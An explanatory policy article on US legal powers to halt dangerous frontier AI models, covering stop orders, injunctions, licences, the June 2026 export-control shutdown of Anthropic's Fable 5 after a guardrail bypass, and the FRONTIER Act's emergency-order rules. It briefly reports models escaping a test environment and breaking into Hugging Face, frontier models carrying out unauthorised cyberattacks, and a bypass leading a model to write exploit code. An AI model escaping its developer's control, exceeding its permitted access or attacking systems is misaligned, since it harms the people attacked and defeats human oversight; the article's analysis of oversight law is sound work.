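# Government powers to halt dangerous AI systems, and the place of local authorities

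## What it means to halt an AI system, and who can do it

The power to halt an AI system is the legal authority to make a company stop running, releasing or building a system that threatens serious harm. Governments have long held such powers over mines, factories and medicines, but few hold them over frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. In the United States, nearly every such power was still a bill, a draft or a recommendation in early December 2026. When the federal government took Anthropic's model Fable 5 offline in June 2026, it used an export-control directive.

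Pressure for new powers grew in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. That same week, Anadolu Agency reported, a Democrat and a Republican in the House of Representatives introduced a bill to let the federal government order companies to slow, suspend or shut down such systems. The company, not an official, would carry out the order on its own servers, so the newspapers' term "kill switch" is a little misleading.

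### Six steps, from first warning to lifted order

Suppose a company in San Francisco offers a general model to tens of millions of people. The model is hosted, meaning it runs on servers the company controls or rents, so the company can cut off access centrally. Some months after release, criminals work out how to make the model break into the control systems of water utilities. Halting the model takes six steps: monitoring, a finding of danger, an order, a check on compliance, a review, and a decision to lift the order.

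Monitoring falls mostly to the developer, which holds the logs. Tests before release may well have missed the problem. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), an early proposal for how developers should handle incidents, points out that users keep finding ways to make a released model more capable than it was when the company tested it. The government then has to learn of the problem. On signing a California law for this purpose, the Governor of California (2025) announced that companies and the public would report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The usual deadline is 15 days. An expert panel proposed cutting it to 48 hours in November 2026, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

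Next, an official must find that the facts meet the law's trigger. US bills on frontier models mostly reserve their strongest measures for imminent catastrophic risk, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of state and international rules, puts the usual threshold at more than 50 to 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. The water attacks show how hard such a threshold can be to apply, because nobody has died yet and the official has to forecast whether anyone will, using logs and test results that few people can read.

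A halt order could follow the example of mining law. Under the U.S. Code, a federal inspector who finds an imminent danger in a mine decides how far the danger extends and, without going to a judge, orders the operator to withdraw people from that area. The inspector must sign a written order that describes the danger in detail. An order against the San Francisco company would need to specify just as precisely which versions of the model, users and functions it covers.

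Compliance with an order to halt is harder to check for an AI system than for a mine, where an inspector can see whether the tunnel is empty. A hosted model may run on thousands of machines in several data centres, and the company's own staff could go on using it after the public has lost access. Inspectors would need server records and probably a site visit.

An order may or may not stay in force while the company contests it. A mine operator has 30 days to apply to an independent commission, and neither the commission nor the courts may grant temporary relief in the meantime. Under the gentler rule that California's panel proposed for AI, an order would take effect at once, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Temporary relief may matter more than the final ruling to a company that loses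 revenue every hour its system is halted.

A mine order normally lasts until an inspector determines that the danger and its cause no longer exist. This is harder to determine for the model. The company will report that it has fixed the fault, and somebody has to test that claim. Even if the testers cannot reproduce the attack, someone else might be able to.

### The legal instruments

The mine inspector's order is a *stop order*, a binding instruction that an executive agency issues without first going to court. Some proposals add a *provisional order*, a short-term stop order that the agency issues on a preliminary determination, before the full finding and hearing.

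The procedure is different when the same danger arises in an ordinary factory. Under OSHA's *Procedures to Counteract Imminent Dangers*, the workplace-safety inspector warns the employer and the workers, and recommends that the Secretary of Labor go to court. Only a federal judge can compel the employer to stop. If the judge issues the order without notifying the employer, it expires after five days at most.

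The judge issues an *injunction*, a court order to do something or to stop doing it. The Federal Judicial Center, the research and education agency of the US federal courts, distinguishes three kinds. A temporary injunction is for emergencies, and a judge may grant it without hearing the other side. A preliminary injunction requires notice and a hearing, and lasts while the case is pending. A permanent injunction usually follows a trial. Anyone seeking a temporary or preliminary injunction in the United States must show that they will probably win the case, that money could not repair the injury, that refusing the injunction would do more harm than granting it, and that it would not damage the public interest.

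A *permit* is permission that a company needs before it starts, often for one particular place, and it can carry conditions. A *licence*, in everyday use, belongs to a company, a person or a product more than to a site. Federal law does not separate the two. The *Administrative Procedure Act* (National Archives), the statute on how federal agencies act, uses "license" to cover permits, certificates and approvals alike. Both permits and licences put the burden on the applicant at the start. Once the company is operating, the burden shifts, and a federal agency that wants to suspend a licence must usually give written notice and a chance to put things right, unless the breach was wilful or public safety requires faster action.

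The term "recall" comes from product law. Article 3 of the EU's AI Act, which defines the Act's terms, extends it to disabling a system that organisations are already using, and reserves "withdrawal" for keeping a system from reaching the market. A hosted model cannot be sent back, so recalling it amounts to switching off access.

*Preemption* occurs when a higher government's law displaces a lower government's law. It does not itself halt an AI system, but it determines which government's decision to halt one takes effect. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023) divides it into express preemption, where a federal statute or regulation explicitly displaces state law, and implied preemption, where a court infers that federal law does so. States can displace their own cities' rules in much the same way.

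| Instrument | Who acts | When | On what proof | What follows disobedience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop order | An executive agency | On finding danger, before any court hearing | The agency's own written finding | Fines, and a court injunction to enforce the order |
| Injunction | A judge, at the request of an agency or an injured party | Before, during or after a trial | Evidence that meets the court's test | Money penalties, contempt of court |
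| Permit | A central or local authority, often for one site | Before the activity starts; later, on a breach | The applicant shows that it meets the conditions | Fines, closure of the site |
| Licence | Usually a central authority, for a company or product | Before the activity starts; later, on a breach | The applicant shows that it meets the standard | Fines, loss of the licence |
| Recall | The provider, or a national product-safety body | After the product has reached users | A finding that the product is unsafe or breaks the rules | Fines, a ban on sale |
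| Preemption | Congress or a federal agency; judges settle disputes | When state or local law enters a field that federal law controls | The words of the federal law, or a conflict with it | The lower government cannot enforce its rule |

Under Section 558 in the National Archives text, an American federal agency may issue orders and impose sanctions only within the jurisdiction that a statute has delegated to it. An official may therefore be certain that the San Francisco model is dangerous and still have no lawful way to stop it, which is why so much of the argument concerns new statutes.

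### Between a patch and a shutdown

Most halts need not be total. *Deployment Corrections* describes a range of restrictions that a developer can combine. The *AI Kill Switch Act*, a July 2026 bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, adopts both the term and the idea.

The mildest response to the water attacks is a patch, in which the company retrains the model to refuse such requests or filters out answers that look like attack code. Honest users hardly notice. But this retraining steers the model away from dangerous answers without removing the underlying ability, and attackers will look for another way to reach it. *Deployment Corrections* describes a scenario in which a company's filters fail faster than its engineers can repair them, and the company eventually withdraws the model from all users.

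The company can block the offending users if it knows who they are, but identifying them is harder when they reach the model through another firm's app. It can also limit access to customers it has already vetted, or disable one capability, such as running code or using outside tools, while leaving ordinary conversation available.

Reducing the computing power behind the model or capping the number of requests slows everyone, not only the attackers. In another of the paper's scenarios, a company brings back an hourly cap after political operatives use its model to destabilise a small country, but exempts emergency services and energy companies. Returning to an earlier model may harm users less than any of these measures, provided the earlier model does not have the same fault.

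Full suspension also comes in degrees. A company can take the model off the market, cut the power to the servers, or delete the weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model). Deleting every copy is irreversible, which makes it unsuitable for an order that a court might overturn a month later, and the AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to preserve the weights.

Measures short of a full shutdown are useful because other people come to depend on a model. Hardly anyone had built anything on Microsoft's chatbot Tay when it was withdrawn after 16 hours, or on Meta's science model Galactica when it was withdrawn after three days. But hospitals or power companies may rely on a model, and *Deployment Corrections* warns that a sudden shutdown could itself kill people in some industries. California's panel accordingly recommended the least restrictive measure that removes the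 threat. That principle seems right, though officials would have to know during an emergency how much restriction will be enough.

### Development, internal use and deployment

*Development* is mainly the training of a model. *Deployment* comes later and means making the model available to people outside the developer. *Internal use* happens alongside both and means use of the model by the developer's own staff and software.

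An order against deployment doesn't cover internal use or development. In the Hugging Face incident, one of the two models was still in internal testing, so there was no public release to suspend. The California Legislature already treats internal use as a separate source of catastrophic risk in its 2025 reporting law. Some federal proposals also cover development. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict it, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

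A halt is harder for outsiders to verify at earlier stages of an AI system's development. Anyone can check whether a public model still answers, but only a company's employees, its cloud provider or a resident inspector would know whether the company has really paused a training run.

### Systems with an address and systems without one

A robotaxi can do harm only on the streets where it drives, so the government that controls those streets can end the danger there by banning the service, if the operator obeys. State law determines whether the city or the state has that power.

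The San Francisco model has no such tie. Its servers may be in Virginia and Oregon, its users live everywhere, and the water utilities under attack may be in Ohio. An Ohio city has nothing to revoke, because the company never needed its permission to answer requests over the internet. A Virginia county has the building and land-use approvals that the data centre needed. But if the county closed the building, the company could move the work to machines elsewhere, and the attacks would then resume.

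Data centres are therefore an unusual case, because the buildings are fixed in place but the models inside them can be moved. Local authorities have some control over the buildings, and voters want them to have it. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's review of the midterm elections, counts more than 40 ballot measures that passed to restrict data centres. Such measures can keep a data centre out of a town, and enough of them might slow the whole industry by making computing power scarce, but they don't give any town a way to stop a particular dangerous model.

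Even central authorities cannot halt every model. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it on their own machines. An order can stop the developer from distributing more copies, but it does not recover those already made. The same is true of a hosted model once somebody has stolen and published its parameters.

### What the dispute is about

In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026), published in the legal journal Lawfare, Klaassen and Frazier complain that lawmakers have left three choices unclear: who would halt an AI system, what they would shut off, and when that would be justified.

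One difference between halting powers is the legal instrument. A regulator who can issue stop orders can act within hours but may act wrongly. A judge is slower and has to hear evidence. Under a licence requirement, the dispute takes place before the model is released. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three federal proposals, none of them law. Two were before Congress in the first week of December 2026: the MONITOR Act, which would require approval before release, and the draft SAFE AI Act, which would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency halting orders almost immediately. The third, a draft circulated by Anthropic, was not before Congress and would require the government to go to court first.

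The level of government also matters. A central authority can reach a hosted model in a way that a city cannot, but that authority may be the federal government or a state such as California. The White House has pressed for a federal law that would preempt state rules on AI, while the three proposals of December would all leave stronger state laws in force. The state laws and bills that CSIS compared mostly require safety plans and incident reports, and the newer ones no longer require the ability to shut a model down.

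The remaining choice is whose technical judgement to rely on, since neither a judge nor a mayor can tell from a log file whether a model is about to help someone poison a reservoir. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies. MONITOR and FRONTIER would rely on independent verification organisations, which are private assessors that the government licenses. Those assessors need access to the models, and at present the companies decide whether to hire them. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs, because they want the labs to keep working with them.

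## The June 2026 order that took Fable 5 offline

The directive against Fable 5 was formally a licence requirement but functioned as a stop order. It reached Anthropic three days after the model's release and stayed in force for 18 days, and no court ruled on whether it was lawful. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) described it as the US government's first use of export controls to take a commercial AI product, rather than hardware, off the market.

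### From the Amazon report to the shutdown

Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong guardrails to block requests for help with cyberattacks and other dangerous work. Mythos 5 had fewer guardrails, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. A person close to the company told Reuters that Anthropic had tested Fable 5 with the government before the release and had its approval (Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

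Two days later Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, warned the administration that its researchers had found a way round the guardrails. According to Anthropic's post *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the bypass led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic. It was responding to the administration's request for feedback, according to Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat*, which draws on reporting by Politico.

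On Friday 12 June, senior officials, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, held three calls with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whom they wanted to withdraw the model voluntarily. He replied that the bypass was narrow and posed no serious threat. Digital Today reported that the administration had the National Security Agency review Amazon's findings and judged the evidence sufficient. Bessent told Amodei that he was making the wrong decision. According to NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*, White House officials gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down. Anthropic did not mention this deadline in its posts, and said only that the order took effect immediately.

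Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 that afternoon, Washington time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). "Until further notice", he wrote, the company had to apply for "an individually-validated license" before it supplied either model to any destination worldwide or to any foreign person, wherever located. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reprints the passage from Bloomberg. Lutnick warned that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, but he gave no details. He also threatened criminal and civil penalties.

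Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that a "foreign person" is anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful resident of the United States, or any organisation incorporated elsewhere. The order therefore left Americans free to use both models. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening. Its other models stayed available. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, lost access to the two models while it was evaluating them.

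### The government's case and Anthropic's reply

A senior White House official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours" (a remark also carried by IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists). David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, gave the fullest public defence, which *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises. Sacks said that a partner trusted by both sides had demonstrated a bypass serious enough to help make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic refused the administration's request to fix the flaw or pull the model. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reported that another official blamed the company's "recklessness" in handling the flaw.

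Officials were also worried about who was already using Mythos. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a source who said the White House acted partly on suspicions that a China-linked group had gained access to the model. *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions* (Duncan, 2026) reports that officials had considered export controls some weeks earlier, because Anthropic had given a South Korean telecommunications company access to Mythos, but held off once Anthropic revoked it. Concern about foreign access explains the choice of an export control better than the bypass does. A way around the guardrails helps American criminals as much as foreign ones, and the order did nothing about criminals in the United States.

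A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had not refused to resolve the issue (*They screwed us*, 2026). Anthropic also disputed the danger. It reported that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including its older Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an exploit. If that is right, taking Fable 5 offline deprived attackers of almost nothing. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company that weekend. But Anthropic ran those tests itself with a great deal of money at stake, and the government published neither its evidence nor the NSA's review, so outsiders had no good way to decide between the two accounts.

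The government still has a reasonable point. If the bypass had been as serious as Sacks claimed and the developer had declined to act, officials would have needed to compel a response within hours, and Congress had given them no power designed for that.

Some observers suspected that a grudge was behind the order. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March, and that decision was still being litigated in November 2026 in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (Krumins and Ligon, 2026). Sacks denied any connection (Fortune, 2026).

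### How the controls came off

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce Department officials on 15 June. Over the next two weeks, the company trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens users' requests and the model's answers. By Anthropic's count, it blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. Researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's model-testing body, tested both the old and new safeguards and, according to the company, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

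Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, came back first. In a letter of 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic restore access for a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. He kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5, the public version, stayed blocked for four more days.

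Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. In return, he wrote, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks proactively, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity, while Mythos 5 would go only to approved US organisations. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, reported these terms and noted that the two sides negotiated them in private and left no guidance for the next company. Anthropic also promised officials expanded access to its most advanced models before release, and computing power for government tests. An executive order of 2 June had only asked developers to provide early access voluntarily. Anthropic had worked with government testers for nearly two years and might well have agreed anyway, but it made these promises while its leading product was off the market.

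According to Anthropic's dates, the order was in force for 18 days, from 12 June to 30 June. Fable 5 returned to users on 1 July, so the public went without it for 19 days. Published counts of the outage range from two weeks to three.

### Whether access to a model is an export

Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, under which the Commerce Department controls exports of civilian technology that also has military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the detailed rules and can send a company a private "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public consultation. The bureau has used these letters fairly often to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, such letters usually concern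 specific trading partners, and none had been as broad as the one to Anthropic.

Lutnick cited two provisions in the letter. One allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, and an export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used it before. The other concerns military-intelligence users from a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, which makes it a strange basis for an order that covered Canadian programmers.

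The order applied to foreigners in the United States through the rule on *deemed exports*. Under the regulations, anyone who releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the US has exported it to that person's home country. If an engineer in San Francisco gives a Chinese colleague the design of a controlled device, the law treats that as an export to China. The rule covers foreigners' use of Fable 5 only if answering a user's prompt "releases" the model.

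The main objection is that the model's weights stay on the company's servers and users receive only its answers. Harvard Law Review's essay finds the bureau's past positions unhelpful to the government. In a 2016 rule, the bureau explained that a brief look at an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access is not a release either. It has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations.

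The government's best counterargument is probably distillation, in which someone puts huge numbers of questions to a model and trains a rival on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. On this view, access to the answers eventually amounts to access to the technology. But the regulations exempt object code, the machine-readable form of a program, from the deemed-export rule, even though a patient engineer can work back from it to the source code. The essay asks why laborious extraction should count for a model when it does not count for ordinary software.

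Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, was more sympathetic to the government and called its authority plausible. He distinguished between controls on the model's weights, on its answers, and on access to it. Export law fits the weights best, but controlling them would affect only foreign employees who can handle them, perhaps including some of the researchers needed to repair the fault. The answers might also fit, because the regulations define "technology" to include information necessary for developing or using controlled items, and a reply that helps someone build a cyber weapon could meet that definition. The case for controlling access is the weakest. In January the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to remote use, which suggests that existing law does not cover it.

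Rozenshtein wrote on 15 June, before Bloomberg published the letter. The letter weakens the theory about answers, because Lutnick imposed the requirement on the two models by name and did not identify any dangerous outputs or the controlled items those outputs might help to build.

A further objection rests on the Berman Amendment, in which Congress barred the president from using the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the statute behind most US sanctions, to restrict "informational materials". That category arguably includes a model's answers. The amendment doesn't limit the export statute Lutnick cited, so it could not have defeated the order by itself, but it does limit sanctions law, the obvious fallback. Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, and the amendment would make it harder to extend that approach to Fable 5. Another objection is based on the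 export regulations, which contain a milder exception for software that is already widely disseminated. Anthropic could plausibly have claimed that exception, according to the *Harvard Law Review* essay.

The *major questions doctrine* is a Supreme Court rule of interpretation that requires an agency claiming power over a matter of vast economic or political importance to show that Congress clearly granted that power. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes the doctrine as central to the Court's February 2026 decision to strike down the administration's emergency tariffs. Commerce could reply that Congress authorised controls on emerging technology in 2018 and has long left the deemed-export rule alone. But neither fact shows that Congress had in mind switching off an online service with hundreds of millions of users. This objection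 would have the widest reach of all the objections, since it would apply to almost any older statute that an agency might use against a model.

### The Legion suit

A customer, not Anthropic, took these arguments to court. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that builds software for lawyers, sued in the federal court in Washington on 23 June. The company is American, but some of its developers are Canadians working from Canada, whom the order would have cut off even if Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality. Legion asked the judge to set the directive aside and said it would meanwhile seek a preliminary injunction, which requires a showing of likely irreparable harm. In its complaint, Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" and argued that it could not regain ground lost to competitors during the outage. It also argued that the order went beyond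 every statute that could conceivably authorize it.

Legion's chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, gave a broader reason for suing: "Who's to say they can't do this any other time against another company" (Business Standard, *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*). Anthropic did not join the case and said it was grateful to the administration for working to resolve the matter.

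*Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reported on 7 July that Legion had voluntarily dropped its suit days after the government rescinded the directive. Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case had been about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process" (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, 2026). No judge has ruled on that question, and the Commerce Department could try the same theory again.

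### Criteria, findings, time limits and appeal

Under mining law, an operator receives a written description of the danger, the order ends once the danger has passed, and the operator can apply to an independent commission. Anthropic had none of these protections. The company has an obvious interest in saying so, but in its statement on the night of the order it accepted that government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

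There were no published criteria for what would trigger an order. On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick what "principled distinctions" his department was drawing among advanced models, and what analysis it had done before acting. The government treated OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, differently. It asked the company to limit the model to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

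Part of the difficulty is technical, because the industry has no agreed measure of how serious a bypass is. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others have begun drafting one. It would score a bypass on how much it adds to what attackers can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account of the Amazon report, the bypass would have scored close to zero on the first criterion. The scale would give officials and developers a common standard for discussing severity, but a regulator could hardly let the companies set the threshold for halting their own products.

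Critics of the order agree more on requiring written findings than on any other reform. The Atlantic Council would require the government to make a finding of "broad, ongoing harm" before suspending a widely used model, and to send a copy to congressional committees within 48 hours. The paperwork is a modest demand, but the standard looks too strict. It would have blocked the June order, as critics would like, but it would also block an order against a model that is about to cause a disaster.

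The usual proposal for time limits, as the Atlantic Council puts it, is that emergency orders expire after 30 days unless the government renews them with new evidence. That would not have shortened the June order, which lasted 18 days. Rasser proposes a 72-hour emergency review before any temporary order, followed by independent validation and a written determination within 30 days. This might have spared Anthropic's customers the shutdown altogether if the review had supported the company's account. It would also leave a truly dangerous model running for three days unless its developer chose to act sooner.

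Lutnick's letter explained how to apply for a licence, but applications went to his own department, which had issued the order. The other option was to sue, and Legion's lawsuit was a week old when the controls were lifted. Courts can rule quickly on a temporary injunction, but an agency that lifts its order before a ruling may never have to defend it. A right of appeal would therefore do little for a company in Anthropic's position unless the reviewing body had to decide within days.

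## The case for orders issued by a regulator

The Commerce Department used an export control statute to halt Fable 5. Supporters of a dedicated stop order want Congress to write a statute for AI that lets a regulator halt a system without going to a judge first. Their main arguments concern speed, secret evidence and national reach.

AI systems may do damage faster than lawyers can prepare a case. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reported that frontier models have already carried out unauthorised cyberattacks. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports mandatory audits, told AP that models become harder to oversee as they grow more powerful. A government lawyer who wants an injunction has to turn log files into sworn evidence and persuade a judge that the government will probably win. The judge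 may never have seen such a file. A regulator that has followed the model for months could sign an order the same day. In June, Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic about a day after Amazon's warning.

The argument that a regulator would be faster than a court can be overstated. A judge can grant a temporary injunction within hours, but assembling the proof takes time. A regulator would be faster largely because it could act on less evidence, and it would make more mistakes for the same reason.

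The evidence may also be secret. Officials might learn from an intercepted message that a foreign group can bypass a model's safeguards, and an agency with cleared staff can act on the message without showing it to anyone else. Judges can read classified material too, but the company's lawyers often cannot, and arguments about what they may see take days.

A national regulator can give the developer of a hosted model one instruction that applies to every user. Without a national regulator, the San Francisco company whose model was used by criminals against water utilities might receive an order from California to disable its coding tools and another from Ohio to cut off all Ohioans. But a mistaken national order takes the model away from every hospital and power company that uses it at once.

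### What would trigger an order under the FRONTIER Act

The most detailed version of such a power is section 8 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced on 23 July. LegiScan's bill-tracking entry, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), lists three sponsors from each party and shows the bill pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Purser called the bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date but wanted changes to the text. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in August another sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, pressed for a September committee vote and for new language on containing models, prompted by the Hugging Face break-in.

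Trahan has since revised the bill. According to Targeted News Service, she released a summary of the new version on 19 November and promised the full text later. The main reported change is that stricter state laws would remain in force. A week later the text had not appeared, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), and in early December Hashim and colleagues noted that Obernolte had not formally joined the new version. The July text is therefore still the best guide to how emergency orders would work, though the revision may have changed some details.

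Under the July FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a developer's work on a frontier model, its deployment or its internal use, on finding that the activity presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The definition has two layers. A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that the model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident the model must do at least one of the following:

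- give help that is not publicly available with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

An *imminent* catastrophic risk is then any catastrophic risk that is "present or impending".

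This standard is looser than it sounds, because the risk must exist now but the disaster can come later. A model that today creates a material chance of killing 50 people next year seems to qualify. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification of AI, welcomed the bill but asked for tools that would let the government press companies to fix weaknesses early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". Read literally, the bill already lets the Secretary act fairly early, though only with its bluntest tool. A judge might well give "imminent" its ordinary meaning and disagree.

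The trigger may not have covered Fable 5. Anthropic's main defence was that weaker models could find the same software vulnerabilities. The bill excludes information that is publicly accessible in similar form, but only if it comes from "a source other than a foundation model", so a rival chatbot's answers would not qualify for the exclusion. Anthropic could still have argued that help from other public models made the assistance "publicly available" under the weapons clause. The Secretary would have had more difficulty showing that the potential harm was large enough. The bypass, as Anthropic described it, was far from causing 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, unless the classified evidence showed something much worse.

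### From provisional order to final order

The Secretary would have to start with a provisional order, because the FRONTIER Act allows a final order only while a provisional one is in force. The Secretary could issue the provisional order on a preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk, without waiting for a technical assessment. The developer would normally receive notice first, with a chance to fix the problem and to be heard. If the danger is too immediate for that, the Secretary could skip the notice, but would have to deliver a written explanation for doing so with the order and promptly afterwards offer the developer the chance to fix the problem.

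The bill sets no minimum notice period. An official could give a company 90 minutes, as White House officials reportedly gave Anthropic in June, and claim to have complied.

Otherwise, the developer would know far more than Anthropic did. The order must name the models, describe "with reasonable particularity" the activities that create the risk, give a timetable for compliance and state the criteria for lifting the restrictions. It must also describe any fix that could remove the danger. The Secretary could restrict particular users, purposes or channels of access, or make the restriction depend on whether certain safeguards are in place. For example, the San Francisco company might have to stop its model from running code for unvetted customers until it installed a working filter, but could still offer everything else.

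Section 8 does not require the Secretary to choose the narrowest order at the outset. But the Secretary must rescind any part of an order once the activity it restricts would no longer present an imminent catastrophic risk, so an order that was too broad from the start should become narrower. The developer can apply for this at any time, and the Secretary has 14 days to answer.

The developer also has 10 days from receiving the provisional order to ask for a hearing. The Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide. The provisional order ends 45 days after service, seven days after the hearing decision, or when a final order replaces it, whichever comes first. The table shows how the timetable depends on how quickly the developer applies, assuming the Secretary uses all 30 days and issues no final order.

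| Event | Developer applies on day 10 | Developer applies on day 1 |
|---|---|---|
| The Secretary serves the provisional order, which takes effect at once | Day 0 | Day 0 |
| Deadline for the hearing decision | Day 40 | Day 31 |
| Seven days after the decision | Day 47 | Day 38 |
| Overall limit on a provisional order | Day 45 | Day 45 |
| The provisional order lapses | Day 45 | Day 38 |

A developer that applies before day 8 therefore shortens the order's maximum length. If the developer waits until day 10, the decision may come as late as day 40, leaving the Secretary five days to issue a final order before the existing one lapses on day 45.

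If the department missed that deadline, the Secretary could not issue a second provisional order against the same activity unless the facts had materially changed. The Secretary could not issue a final order either, because that requires a provisional one to be in force. This stops officials from issuing one 45-day order after another indefinitely, but it also means that a dangerous model could lawfully return to service because the department finished its paperwork a day late.

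At the hearing, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order and give the developer all the information behind it. The disclosure clause has no exception for classified material, which undercuts one of the main arguments for giving the power to an agency. If the Secretary acts on an intercepted message, he or she must either show it to the developer or defend the order without it. The hearing is also less independent than one before the mine operators' commission, because the Secretary who issued the order decides the case and may choose the hearing officer.

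A final order requires the full written finding, with its factual basis and the main reasons. If the department has published methods for judging such risks, the Secretary must apply them and attach the result. If it has published none, the bill requires no technical assessment. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new official whom the Secretary appoints, but can reject that official's advice.

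Final orders last 90 days, and the Secretary can renew them for up to 90 days at a time. The bill does not limit the number of renewals, but each one needs a new finding based on current facts. An order that became final on day 45 would run to day 135, and one full renewal would extend it to day 225. Ninety days is three times the term that the Atlantic Council proposed. That seems defensible for a fault that takes months of retraining to repair, but long for one that needs only a better filter. In the second case, the developer would depend on the Secretary being willing to rescind the order.

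### When a court could review an order

The July summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) describes "exclusive judicial review" in the federal district court in Washington, with an appeal to the D.C. Circuit, which is accurate for a final order. The judge must set a schedule within 10 days of the suit and move as fast as possible. The order stays in force unless the judge suspends it, and the judge may do so only after determining that it is arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. On lawfulness, this is stricter than the ordinary test for temporary relief, which requires a company to show only that it will probably win, not that the order is in fact unlawful. The ordinary test also has other conditions, including irreparable harm.

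The FRONTIER Act treats provisional orders differently, denying every court jurisdiction to review or suspend one "before a final order has been issued", apart from certain constitutional claims. In the first column of the table, the developer could wait until day 45 for a final order and then up to 10 more days just for the judge to set a schedule. A developer that gave up its hearing might get a final order sooner, because the Secretary could issue one as soon as the 10-day application period had passed. But the Secretary would not have to, and the developer would have lost its best chance to see the evidence.

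If the Secretary never issues a final order and the provisional one lapses, the condition for ordinary review is never met. On the plain wording, a company could lose its leading product for 45 days and have no right afterwards to ask a judge whether the order was justified.

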